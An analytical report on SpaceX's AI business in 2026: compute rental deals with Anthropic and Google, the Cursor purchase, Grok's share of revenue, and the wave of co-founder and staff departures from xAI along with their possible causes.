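By 12 June SpaceX had also agreed to rent computing power to Google. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) put the price at $920 million a month. In November, The New York Times gave a figure of roughly $800 million, according to *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026). The two companies may have changed the terms, or the lower figure may be what Google paid before it received all the capacity.

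Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, found that the large contracts depended partly on computers that SpaceX had yet to install and that were due by 30 September. The contracts also allowed cancellation on 90 days' notice, so the totals in news reports are what customers would pay if nobody cancelled early.

Anthropic's commitment grew quickly. In September Reuters reported that it could reach $84.5 billion, according to 龙, in *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光*. Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October gave a still higher maximum. 龙 also lists the start-up Reflection AI as a SpaceX customer.

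| Date in 2026 | Source | Capacity | Payment | Earliest notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Anthropic | Over 220,000 chips at Colossus 1 | | |
| 20 May | SpaceX | Parts of Colossus II added | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | |
| 12 June | SpaceX's final prospectus, in Cape Fear Advisors | About 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | After three months |
| September | Reuters, in 龙 | | Up to $84.5 billion in total | |
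| 26 October | Anthropic's prospectus, in Cape Fear Advisors | | Up to $120.5 billion in total; about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery, expected in December | January and March 2027 |

The monthly fee in the October terms is about two and a half times the June fee, so Anthropic must be renting many more chips, paying more for each one, or both. The notice period is still 90 days, but SpaceX has to wait longer before it can give notice.

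### The purchase of Cursor

Cursor makes a popular tool for writing software with AI. In April SpaceX agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and to work with it to improve AI models, including Grok. SpaceX also gained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares. If it gave up that right, it would owe Cursor a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. After the public offering, SpaceX would have had to pay that $10 billion in cash, whereas it could buy Cursor by issuing new shares. These terms made a purchase fairly likely from the start.

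SpaceX wanted Cursor's data as well as its customers. Programmers using the tool write instructions, correct the AI's attempts and test the results, which leaves a detailed record of what worked. SpaceX told investors that it expected this record to improve Grok's training. Coding was also where Grok was furthest behind. Pearl (2026), in *Not 'Used to Losing'*, cites a Bloomberg report that xAI's own staff often used Claude for coding.

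SpaceX completed the purchase around 15 August. Cursor had lost 45 people since April, according to The Information's reporting in Pearl, but it was hiring and its total staff had recently grown.

### How much of the AI revenue comes from Grok

Even before the rentals, most of the revenue SpaceX reported for its AI segment came from advertising. According to jmaietta's breakdown of the S-1, advertising made up $1.84 billion, or 58%, of the segment's $3.2 billion in revenue in 2025. The remaining $1.36 billion came from "AI solutions and infrastructure", a category broader than Grok.

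The Anthropic deal affected the segment's results within weeks. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the segment's revenue grew 247% in the second quarter to $2.56 billion, and $1.6 billion of that came from new cloud contracts. Without those contracts, revenue would have been about $0.96 billion, including X's advertising and subscriptions, or roughly 30% more than a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the segment's operating loss narrowed to $1.26 billion from $2.47 billion in the first quarter.

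In the third quarter, revenue reached $7.56 billion, up from $813 million a year earlier. SpaceX's report for that quarter attributes 34.5% of the whole company's revenue to a customer identified only as "Customer B". Cape Fear Advisors calculates that share as about $5.03 billion. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that Customer B is Anthropic. The amount is consistent with that report, since it averages $1.68 billion a month, which is between the June fee and the full fee that Anthropic expects to pay from December.

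If Customer B is Anthropic and all its payments were for computing power, those payments made up two-thirds of the segment's revenue and three-quarters of its growth over the year. The other $2.5 billion must include revenue from Google, any smaller computing customers, Cursor after mid-August, X's advertising, and subscriptions to X and Grok. Google can't have paid $800 million in each of the three months, because that would leave only about $130 million for everything else. Google probably paid the full price for only part of the quarter, or not at all.

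Grok's share of the segment's third-quarter revenue must have been small. SuperGrok subscriptions, at the earlier estimate of about $57 million a month, would make up 2.3% of it. Chkaiban's estimate from May puts Grok's revenue at no more than about $250 million a quarter, or 3.3%. Grok may have earned more by the autumn, but its revenue would have had to triple from that limit to reach a tenth of the total.

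SpaceX's AI segment supplied 52% of the company's revenue in the third quarter. The segment includes advertising and Cursor as well as computing power rentals, so the share from rentals must be lower than 52%. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, says that rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's money.

SpaceX's filings omit details that would make these calculations easier. Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX had not named Anthropic in any filing since the June prospectus, and SpaceX has not filed the contracts. When the US securities regulator asked about the unfiled contracts in May, SpaceX replied that its business did not depend substantially on them. It argued that either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that it could easily rent the computers to someone else or use them for its own models. That argument is harder to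 accept now that one customer supplies more than a third of the company's revenue. According to EconoTimes, SpaceX also didn't disclose in its third-quarter filing which industries the segment's customers come from.

The AI business is still expensive to run despite the rentals. SpaceX spent $16.44 billion on buildings and equipment for the segment in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue. If Anthropic or Google left, SpaceX would need to find another use for computers it had already paid for.

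### Whether SpaceX was giving up on building models

Peers asked in May whether xAI was becoming a cloud company, and Roytburg described Musk as moving from the race to build the best model towards being the "landlord of AI". The June terms gave this view more support, because they covered about 100,000 more chips than Colossus 1 contained, and some of the chips were at Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5. If SpaceX had rented out only Colossus 1, it could have been clearing out an old site while keeping the new one for Grok.

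In November, The New York Times reported that Musk had renamed an engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). He also told staff that the money each chip earned mattered more than a model's test scores, Faisal reports. That month the company laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video tool, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

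The chat's name may have been a rebuke rather than a plan. In the same account, Musk warned that AI companies unable to cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting the chips out. He presented renting as a result of failing to compete, which suggests he still wanted his engineers to succeed.

Ludlow reports that SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in the weeks before the public offering that the company had not abandoned its own AI services, which include Grok. SpaceX said in its S-1 that it had enough capacity to train and run its own models as well as serve its customers, and called this a "dual monetization strategy", according to *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*. The company had a strong incentive to say this before selling shares, but its computing capacity did keep growing, from 1 gigawatt in March to 1.4 gigawatts by the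 end of June.

Musk was less confident when he spoke to Cursor's staff in August. Five people described the meeting to The Information, and Pearl summarises their account. Musk said Tesla and SpaceX dominated their markets but xAI had "fallen behind", that he wasn't used to losing, and that Grok badly needed to catch up. He also said AI would become too advanced for people to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did.

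Those remarks are hard to reconcile with a plan to stop building models, and so is the purchase of Cursor. A company that only wanted to rent out computers would have little reason to pay $60 billion for a coding tool and data to train on. SpaceXAI was also still releasing models, including Grok 4.5, its largest so far, in July. Grok 5 had been in training since at least May but had apparently not been released by early August.

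SpaceX's expected sources of income changed more clearly. In August Johnsen said the company could reach $100 billion in annualised revenue by December, and credited cloud contracts and Cursor, according to Fortune. Neither depends on how many people install the Grok app. Johnson, the investment strategist, thought renting out computing power was good for SpaceX in the short run but a weaker business in the long run.

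SpaceX's commitment to Grok will be easier to judge if it needs more computers for its own models. Under the June terms, it could have taken back the capacity it rents to Anthropic by early November 2026, but under the October terms it has to wait until early April 2027 for one part and the end of May for the other.

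## Who left, when and by what route

xAI began losing founders long before SpaceX bought it. Kyle Kosic, who oversaw infrastructure, went back to his former employer OpenAI in mid-2024, as Mathews reported in *One of the original employees at Elon Musk's xAI has left* (2024). Christian Szegedy left in 2025, in February according to Nolan or in May according to Wayt, in *Elon Musk's xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*. Igor Babuschkin followed that August to start a venture capital firm. Three of Musk's eleven co-founders had therefore gone before people could use Grok to alter photographs on X.

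Greg Yang left in January 2026 for health reasons. The other seven left between 9 February and late March. Most of the roles below come from Nolan, Bloomberg and Quiroz-Gutierrez. *华人AI工程师也搭上了SpaceX的财富火箭* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 字母榜, names Zihang Dai and Guodong Zhang as leading figures behind Grok's coding and image tools. Particle.news' *xAI's Last Original Cofounder Leaves as Musk Rebuilds Under SpaceX* describes Ross Nordeen as Musk's "right-hand operator".

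| Co-founder | Work at xAI | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | | Feb or May 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | | Aug 2025 |
| Greg Yang | | Jan 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Reasoning team | 9 Feb 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | Research and safety | Announced 10 Feb |
| Zihang Dai | Coding and image tools, with Zhang | Week of 9 Mar |
| Guodong Zhang | Image generation | Announced 12 Mar |
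| Toby Pohlen | Macrohard, a project to build AI agents for office work | By 16 Mar |
| Manuel Kroiss | | Second half of Mar |
| Ross Nordeen | Operations | Late Mar |

Zhang oversaw the product at the centre of January's scandal. He announced his departure two months after X introduced its main limits on image editing, and within about a week of the paywall in the Grok app. Bloomberg's report on the exits also names Haotian Liu, who worked closely with Zhang. Pohlen had led Macrohard for only a few weeks when he left, and xAI reportedly paused the project.

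### Engineers who left around the purchase

Other technical staff were leaving at the same time as the founders. On 11 February Nolan counted at least six researchers besides Wu and Ba, including Hang Gao, who had announced in the previous few weeks that they were leaving. Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* puts the number at seven or more since the start of the year, though xAI hadn't confirmed that these people had worked there or left. At least three engineers were starting something new together. Vahid Kazemi, another researcher, quit just before the purchase, so The Information's later count should not include him.

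Both of these early tallies rely on public posts. They probably miss many of the people xAI laid off in February, because people who are dismissed often have less reason to announce their departure than people who resign to start a company.

Those layoffs came with a reorganisation. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk told staff on 11 February that xAI would have four main teams: one for the Grok chatbot and its voice product, and one each for coding, the Imagine video product and Macrohard.

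The departures continued through the spring. In mid-March, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that about a dozen senior engineers had left before the latest founders did. By the end of the month, Particle.news reported dozens of departures, along with cuts to parts of Grok Imagine and Macrohard. These figures cover different groups of people, so the increase between them doesn't show how many left each month.

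In the year before the purchase, xAI also lost its general counsel, its finance chief and its head of product engineering, according to Nolan. X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, left in July 2025, and seven months later nobody had replaced her. xAI's next finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April 2026.

### The count of more than 50

Of the more than 50 researchers and engineers The Information counted, at least 11 went to Meta and seven to Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Seven co-founders also left after the purchase, bringing the total to more than 57. Excluding the co-founders, xAI lost about one researcher or engineer every two days between the purchase and mid-May.

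The total of more than 50 combines layoffs, firings and resignations. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit* describes them all as having left to join other technology companies, which overstates what The Information reported. The 18 who went to Meta and Thinking Machines Lab are about a third of the total.

Even those 18 did not necessarily resign. Meta could have hired someone whom xAI had just laid off, and a person who expects to lose a job may resign first. The total could be mostly resignations or mostly dismissals.

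### The teams that lost people

The departures affected the pre-training team under Juntang Zhuang and the teams for coding, world models and voice. The leaders of the last three teams all left in May, according to Stocktwits.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. The team chooses the data, how much of each kind to use, how large the model will be, and how quickly the model adjusts as it learns. A full training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, so the team can't try every option at full size. Instead, it trains many small models and uses the results to predict what will work for a large one.

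Once the full run starts, the team watches for problems such as a sudden rise in prediction errors. It may have to decide quickly whether to continue or go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Much of what the team needs to know to make these decisions comes from previous runs, and new employees can't easily learn it from written instructions.

A pre-training team can be small because most of its work is automated, but almost every other team depends on its results. Training the model afterwards to follow instructions or write better code is much harder if the original model is weak. Losing five people from a pre-training team of ten could do more damage than losing five from a team that maintains one feature of the app.

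Anthropic's payments to SpaceX come to about $3,850 per chip per month. At that price, a training run on 100,000 chips uses roughly $385 million of computing power a month. If inexperienced staff missed a fault and had to repeat a month of training, SpaceX would lose that much computing power and a month against its competitors.

Grok 5 was in training in May, so some of these people may have left during training. The departures and SpaceX's trouble connecting its data centres may help explain why Grok 5 had apparently not come out by early August. But SpaceXAI still had enough people to finish and release Grok 4.5 in July.

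The coding team trains Grok to write and fix code, and it builds tools for programmers. Its leader left in the same month that SpaceXAI released an early version of Grok Build. Zhang and Dai had already left in March, so Grok's coding work lost senior people twice in about two months, even though coding was one of Musk's priorities.

A world model predicts how a scene will change, such as where a thrown ball will go. Developers can use these models to generate video and games or to train robots. Voice engineers work on helping Grok understand speech and answer aloud without long pauses. Both matter for future products, but a setback in either would affect the rest of Grok less than a failed pre-training run would.

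### Whether 50 was a large share

xAI had 200 researchers before the exits, according to Stocktwits, which cited The Information. If all 50 came from that group, a quarter of it left in about three and a half months. At that rate, 64% would leave within a year, although losses right after a takeover and a reorganisation may not continue at the same pace.

The share of researchers who left was probably lower, because The Information's total also includes engineers. If half of the 50 were engineers outside the group of 200, xAI lost one in eight of its researchers, which would still be a serious loss in such a short time.

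The loss looks tiny against other headcounts because they include many people who do different work. The employees section of SpaceX's *S-1/A* (2026), the amended prospectus of 3 June, gives the whole company's workforce but no separate number for AI. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at x ai?* (2026) gives a figure for "x.ai, Inc.", which it describes as a New York firm founded in 2014. Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX runs its AI operations from Palo Alto, California, so the Revelio figure may mix up two companies.

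| Group | Size | 50 people as a share |
|---|---|---|
| xAI researchers before the exits (Stocktwits) | 200 | 25% |
| "x.ai, Inc.", March 2026 (Revelio Labs) | 4,657 | 1% |
| All full-time SpaceX employees, 31 March 2026 (SpaceX) | More than 22,000 | 0.2% |

Even an accurate count of xAI's employees would be a poor basis for comparison, because many label data rather than design models. xAI laid off about 500 people in September 2025, including a third of its data annotation team, according to The Decoder's *xAI cuts 500 jobs*. If all 500 belonged to that team, it had about 1,500 members before the cuts, several times the number of researchers. Those layoffs were ten times the count of 50, but they affected a different kind of work.

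The count also leaves out new hires. In August 2025 Wayt found that xAI had hired at least 19 researchers and engineers from Google alone since the start of that year. A laboratory can lose 50 people and still grow if it hires more than 50, though it would lose experience.

Nolan wrote in February that AI researchers often change employers, but that the scale of the exits at xAI was unusual. The loss of all eleven co-founders supports that judgement for the company's leadership. We can't tell from the total of 50 whether ordinary researchers were leaving xAI faster than other laboratories. That would require comparing the share of researchers who left xAI with the share who left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in the same months, counted in the same way.

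### The letter about SpaceX's prospectus

On 16 June, four days after SpaceX shares began trading, SOC Investment Group, which advises pension funds linked to trade unions, complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that SOC owns no SpaceX stock and had already warned investors about the company's governance.

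SOC wrote that the amended S-1 of 3 June did not disclose that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March. It also objected that SpaceX had omitted Musk's March post about rebuilding xAI. SpaceX had a natural place to mention both in the section of its accounts on important events after the end of the accounting period, which discussed the completion of the xAI purchase.

SOC's main concern was the value of what SpaceX had bought. If later events suggest that an acquired asset is worth less than the amount recorded in a company's accounts, the company may have to run an impairment test. The test compares the recorded amount with the asset's current value, and the company reports a loss if the current value is lower. SOC argued that the departures and Musk's statement could justify such a test, and that SpaceX had not disclosed whether it considered one.

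US accounting rules support part of this argument, since they list changes in key personnel among the events that can require a company to test its goodwill. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that a buyer can't assign to particular assets. SpaceX also told investors that attracting and keeping highly skilled technical staff was one of the barriers to competing in AI. Investors could reasonably want to know that every co-founder except Musk had left.

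The departures do not show that SpaceX overstated xAI's value. Much of that value may come from data centres, which can earn money from other companies even if Grok's researchers leave. SpaceX may also have recorded xAI in its accounts at much less than the $250 billion deal valuation, in which case an impairment test would have started from the lower figure. SpaceX mentioned "changes in personnel" and "organizational restructurings" in its discussion of risks but did not describe the founders' exits.

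The SEC declined to discuss a particular company, and SpaceX did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. SOC was waiting for the SEC to publish its comments on the prospectus, which could show whether SEC staff had asked about an impairment test.

### New managers and new staff

xAI began replacing people in March. It hired Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg from Cursor, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and Musk and a colleague went back through rejected job applications to look for promising candidates. By the end of the month the company had added nearly a dozen people, according to Particle.news. That was far fewer than the number who had left by mid-May, though hiring may have sped up in the meantime.

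The company had tried to attract researchers with its computing power. In February executives highlighted access to a training cluster as powerful as a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Reorganises xAI After SpaceX Merger*. That offer was probably less persuasive after SpaceX rented much of its computing capacity to Anthropic in May.

SpaceX also moved its own managers into the AI business. Michael Nicolls became president of xAI in April. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) updated its chart of the two companies' leadership in early May, after xAI's senior management was reorganised. In June Jack Garabedian, an engineer from SpaceX's Starlink business, took over the team of several hundred experts who help train Grok in subjects such as finance and science. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that he replaced Diego Pasini,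 a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half.

Some experienced engineers stayed on the technical teams after the spring departures. In June 字母榜 named seven of them, including Ronghang Hu, Long Zhao and Ze Liu, and noted that SpaceX's public offering had brought them closer to being able to sell their shares. The list is too short to show how many senior researchers remained.

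A larger group came from Cursor, whose employees began visiting xAI's offices within weeks of SpaceX gaining the option to buy Cursor, according to Wayt, Bratton and Woo in *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount*. After the visits began, more xAI employees left and xAI made further staff cuts. The timing does not show that Cursor's staff chose who should go or that their arrival caused anyone to resign.

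The purchase in August gave SpaceX a working team of software engineers. They may not have replaced the people who left pre-training, because building a good coding tool and training a large model from scratch require different experience. The purchase also makes later headcounts harder to interpret, since the AI business could have more employees than in January even if it had fewer of the researchers who built Grok.

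### The Grok Imagine layoffs

In November, the company laid off roughly 60 people, most of the Grok Imagine team, within about a week, according to The Information. The team therefore had fewer than 120 members before the cuts. It probably did not have many more than 60, because 界面's *SpaceX AI据悉在Grok Imagine视频团队裁员60人* (2026) reports that only a few people stayed to keep the product running.

These layoffs affected about as many people as The Information had counted leaving the Grok group between February and mid-May. How they left is much clearer this time, because the company decided to cut most of one team. It would be wrong to add the 60 to the spring total and say they all chose to leave xAI.

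The cuts completed a rapid decline in Imagine's importance at the company. In February, Imagine had been one of xAI's four main teams, and the company boasted that the tool had made six times as many images as Google's Nano Banana. By November, the company was concentrating on coding tools and an AI agent called Grok Bot, according to 钛媒体's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工*.

Grok Imagine remained available after the layoffs, though its future was uncertain without a full development team. SpaceX still had to make it comply with the EU's new ban on sexualised images of real people, which took effect about three weeks later.

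## Why people left and whether falling use played a part

In the main reports on the departures, no former employee names Grok's falling downloads as a reason for leaving. Former staff complained about long hours, unoriginal work, sexual content and weak safety checks. Other explanations come from unnamed insiders, Musk, or journalists drawing their own conclusions.

The researcher Vahid Kazemi gave the fullest explanation under his own name, in NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI*. The Verge's *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026) draws on interviews with two former employees who asked for anonymity. *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) summarises the Financial Times' March account from inside xAI. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) covers Jimmy Ba's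 exit, and Geo News' *Elon Musk explains reason behind recent xAI exits* quotes Musk's February remarks. Krietzberg asked in May whether xAI still meant to compete, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, but he quoted investors and analysts rather than staff.

| Reason | Who gave it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | Kazemi, in NBC News | Named former employee |
| Burnout and better offers from rivals | Financial Times, in Babu | Unnamed sources |
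| Demands to improve the models | The Next Web, Nolan | Unnamed sources |
| Reorganisation and dismissals | Musk, in Geo News; Financial Times, in Babu | Musk himself; unnamed sources |
| Slower growth inside SpaceX | Kazemi, in NBC News | Named former employee, speaking of colleagues |
| Shares that could fund new companies | Field | Reporter's inference |
| Unoriginal work | Kazemi, in NBC News; two people in Field | Named and unnamed former employees |
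| Sexual content and weak safety checks | Field, Herald Business | Unnamed former employees |
| Doubt that xAI still meant to build leading models | Krietzberg | Inference by a reporter and analysts |

### Hours, pressure and offers from rivals

Kazemi said he worked about 12 hours a day and that the job also took up weekends and holidays. The long hours went back at least to spring 2025, when xAI advised some employees not to take holidays in late spring or early summer, as Siddiqui and colleagues report. Toby Pohlen wrote in his farewell post, quoted in Tangermann's *Elon Musk Orders Sweeping Layoffs as xAI Fails to Catch Up*, that his first priority was to sleep for more than eight hours, but he didn't say that the hours made him leave. Shayan Salehian, who also left, wrote approvingly of the "maniacal urgency" he had learned in more than seven years at Musk's companies, though people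 often keep farewell posts polite.

Managers also wanted better models sooner. The Next Web reports that Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve model performance, and Nolan mentions disputes about the pace of product development. Neither article identifies any training deadlines that staff considered unrealistic. In his own post, Ba thanked Musk and made no complaint. The day after Ba's announcement, Musk told the remaining staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg.

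Rivals could offer a great deal of money. The Next Web puts Meta's largest reported pay packages at up to $300 million over four years, although very few researchers could expect that much. Burnout probably made many of those who left more open to outside offers.

### Shares and doubts about the company's direction

Kazemi told NBC News that after SpaceX bought xAI, many employees realised it would not be the high-growth company they had expected. He had resigned a week before SpaceX announced the purchase, so he was describing other people's thinking, but the deal's valuations support his account. For an employee's shares to double, xAI alone would have had to gain $250 billion in value, while the combined company had to gain $1.25 trillion.

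Field suggested that employees with shares now had more money to pursue their own ideas, and several people left to start companies, including an AI infrastructure firm called Nuraline. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* says that several people who left were using money from the merger. But SpaceX paid for xAI in shares, which did not trade publicly until 12 June. Anyone who left in February would have had to sell them privately or borrow against them to get cash. The coming public offering also gave some employees a reason to stay, because people who leave usually lose the shares they have not yet earned.

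Krietzberg wrote that the agreement to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic suggested xAI "may be waving the white flag" in the race to build leading models, and he cited Grok's fall in downloads as a sign of weakness. Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X told him that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working". SpaceX announced the deal at most ten days before The Information's count appeared, so the deal could have influenced only the last departures unless staff knew about it beforehand. None of the former employees in these reports mentions the deal.

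### Objections to sexual content and weak safety checks

One of Field's sources, who left in early 2026, said many people at xAI were disillusioned by its focus on sexual content and its disregard for safety. He said the company had let its safety team go and kept only basic filters, such as those against child sexual abuse material. The second source said Musk was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship. According to MEXC's *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026), Musk responded to the criticism by saying "everyone's job is safety", which doesn't contradict the claim that xAI no longer had a separate safety team.

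Siddiqui and colleagues report that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Herald Business gives about six at the end of that year and fewer afterwards. The team may have grown in the autumn, or the two counts may cover different jobs. Rivals such as OpenAI had dozens of people doing similar work. Three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced their departures in early December, just before the image trend began.

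Herald Business links Grok's content to the exits most directly. It reports that Grok's pornographic images of real people disturbed engineers, and that some employees left after the company assigned them to work on Ani, the sexualised companion, instead of technical projects. Ani came out in summer 2025, so some of these employees may have left well before SpaceX bought xAI, in which case The Information's count does not include them.

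Even before the January scandal, explicit material had troubled people who trained Grok. Futurism cites interviews from 2025 in which current and former employees said they often came across material related to child sexual abuse. One worker who had quit said, "You have to have thick skin to work here".

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer who became president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives a different account of who was responsible. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Ba ignored this and rejected Kim's proposals. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to company leaders on safety.

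This conflicts with the claim by Field's second source that Musk himself opposed safety measures. Kim's allegations are untested, and neither company immediately responded to Reuters. If the allegations are true, xAI had already lost a senior engineer over safety disputes three months before the image scandal.

### Musk's explanations

Musk presented the February departures as part of a planned change. He told staff that xAI had reached a certain scale and that some people were better suited to a company's early stages. He then wrote on X that the reorganisation had "required parting ways with some people", which implies that xAI dismissed at least some of them. He did not name them, and both Ba and Tony Wu announced their own departures.

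Newser quotes TechCrunch's view that Musk's comments seemed "designed to control the narrative". Musk had a reason to make the exits look orderly, since SpaceX was preparing to sell shares. But the Financial Times's reporting partly supports him. According to Babu's summary of it, managers from SpaceX and Tesla reviewed xAI's work and dismissed several employees whose work they considered inadequate.

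Guodong Zhang's exit shows that dismissals and resignations can be hard to tell apart. According to the same report, Musk blamed him for problems with the coding product and took away his main duties. Zhang then told colleagues he was leaving. The Next Web's statement that every co-founder chose to leave is therefore too simple.

On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations. In February he had attributed the reorganisation to rapid growth, but he was now blaming how he and his co-founders had built the company. That week he also said that "Grok is currently behind in coding". According to Tangermann, staff told the Financial Times that Grok's training data was part of the problem. Musk's complaint was about a product for programmers, and downloads of the consumer app are a poor measure of how well such a product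 is doing.

### Whether falling use drove people out

Many of the senior exits came too early for falling use to explain them. Downloads peaked in January, the month Greg Yang left because of illness and Kazemi resigned. Wu and Ba left in the second week of February. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, Musk was posting in January that "heavy usage growth" was slowing Grok's responses and that the company was adding computers. People usually decide to leave some time before they announce it, so those who left in February may well have decided while Grok was at its most popular.

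The other five co-founders had left by the end of March. Downloads had probably fallen a lot by then, but other figures available inside the company looked better. Grok's AI features had more monthly users in March than in December, and SuperGrok had gained about a million subscribers. Herald Business reports that xAI's models made 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in the first quarter. An employee who saw these numbers in March could reasonably have thought Grok was still growing.

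Falling use is a more plausible explanation for the departures in April or May. Daily app use was falling by April, and employees could have known this before The Wall Street Journal published the download figures on 11 May. The leaders of the coding, world-model and voice teams all left that month. The Information counted more than 50 departures, but without exit dates we can't tell how many people left after the decline became clear.

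Low use of particular features may have played a part earlier by making Musk more demanding. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that xAI's companions had attracted less engagement than expected and that this frustrated Musk. But that was before 11 February, and it concerned one part of Grok that had never met expectations.

Staff complaints about Grok's standing concerned its technology rather than its downloads. Field's first source said xAI was "stuck in the catch-up phase" and never moved clearly ahead of OpenAI or Anthropic. The second saw "almost zero risky bet" in its research. Kazemi found it boring that all the AI labs were building the same thing. Researchers could have had these complaints even if downloads had kept rising.

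Heavy use could have been a reason to leave for employees who objected to Grok's sexual content, which made up most of its traffic according to an estimate that Gruber (2026) quotes. These employees would have had the strongest reason to leave in January, when downloads peaked and Grok was producing sexualised images at the highest rate.

### Whether the departures weakened Grok

The loss of pre-training staff is unlikely to explain the fall in downloads between January and April. Models take months to go from pre-training to release, so people who downloaded Grok in that period were mostly using models built on earlier work. Manuel Kroiss, who led pre-training according to The Next Web, left in the second half of March, too late to affect February's downloads. His absence could have delayed or weakened later models.

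Other departures could have affected users sooner. Engineers who maintain the app can fix a fault within days, and an image team can change its tool in weeks. But by the time Zhang left the image team, downloads had probably been falling for about two months. The paywall that followed was a business decision that xAI could have made even if he had stayed.

The December exits fit the dates better, because xAI added its image-editing tools to X in the same month that the three senior safety employees announced they were leaving. With fewer experienced people to object, the company may have been more likely to release the tools with weak safeguards. The departures could then have contributed to the January surge and, indirectly, to the drop that followed. But X's managers had already ignored repeated warnings from their own safety teams, so keeping those three people might not have changed the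 outcome.

The spring departures may have cost Grok users later in 2026, but the autumn figures are too weak to show whether this happened.

### Whether the same management caused both

Former employees' accounts support the idea that the fall in use and the departures had a common cause. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a push for engagement, and Field's second source said engineers released changes to users immediately, for a long time without human review. These practices led to the image scandal, which brought many people to the app in January, and they also put off some of the staff.

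The same practices may have made Grok less attractive in other ways. The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again* argues that the scandal made Grok harder to sell to companies. This is the reporter's inference, and Grok had few business customers even before January. The first of Field's sources also said that infighting over which features to prioritise sometimes stalled progress, and that many release decisions happened in a company-wide group chat with Musk.

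Musk's general management style explains the timing of the fall less well than the decision to put image editing into X. Employees were already working nights and weekends in 2025, when Grok's downloads grew, so his style can't by itself explain why downloads then fell in early 2026. The image-editing decision probably accounts for only about half of the fall.

The effect on staff is also hard to measure. In February, The Information's Theo Wayt wrote that when Musk focuses on a problem, he often fires people or makes them miserable enough to quit. Wayt expected more senior exits because Musk was dissatisfied with Grok's progress. Five more co-founders left within seven weeks. Wayt's forecast supports the idea that Musk's management drove people out, but it doesn't show how much the image scandal contributed to the departures.

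### Whether the two only coincided

SpaceX's purchase of xAI could have caused the departures, and the end of the image trend could separately have caused the fall in downloads. Employees often leave after a merger, as Field notes, and managers use the occasion to reorganise. Downloads often fall after a burst of publicity. SpaceX could have bought xAI in February whether downloads were rising or falling, because Musk wanted to combine his companies and xAI needed money for computers.

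The founders' exits fit this explanation fairly well, since seven of the eleven came in the eight weeks after SpaceX announced the purchase. If worsening download figures had been the main cause, we would expect more people to leave as the decline continued. Founder departures can't show whether that happened in April and May, because only Musk remained by then.

Coincidence alone is a less convincing explanation for the departures of employees who objected to sexual content, because the image feature connects those departures with the January surge. It better explains the departures of people who left because of the merger or whom xAI dismissed over its coding product. The spring count of more than 50 people may include both groups.

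### What it can mean to call the fall a backdrop

Falling use may have made other reasons for the later departures more persuasive. A researcher who expects the next version of Grok to reach many people may turn down an offer from Meta, but accept it after seeing the audience shrink. That researcher may still give the new job or exhaustion as the reason for leaving.

If 200 researchers received outside offers and Grok's weaker prospects raised the share who accepted from 10% to 12%, 24 people would leave instead of 20. Most of them would have left anyway, and the extra four might never mention downloads, so the effect might not show up in any interview.

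After February, falling use probably had little effect on departures through the value of employees' shares. xAI made up a fifth of the combined company's value when it was bought, so even if Grok's decline had cut the value of the whole AI business by a quarter, the combined company would have lost only 5%. Falling use more likely affected departures by making people less confident that their work on Grok would succeed. That could have influenced some who left in April or May, but it could hardly have influenced those who had decided to leave in January, when downloads were at their highest.
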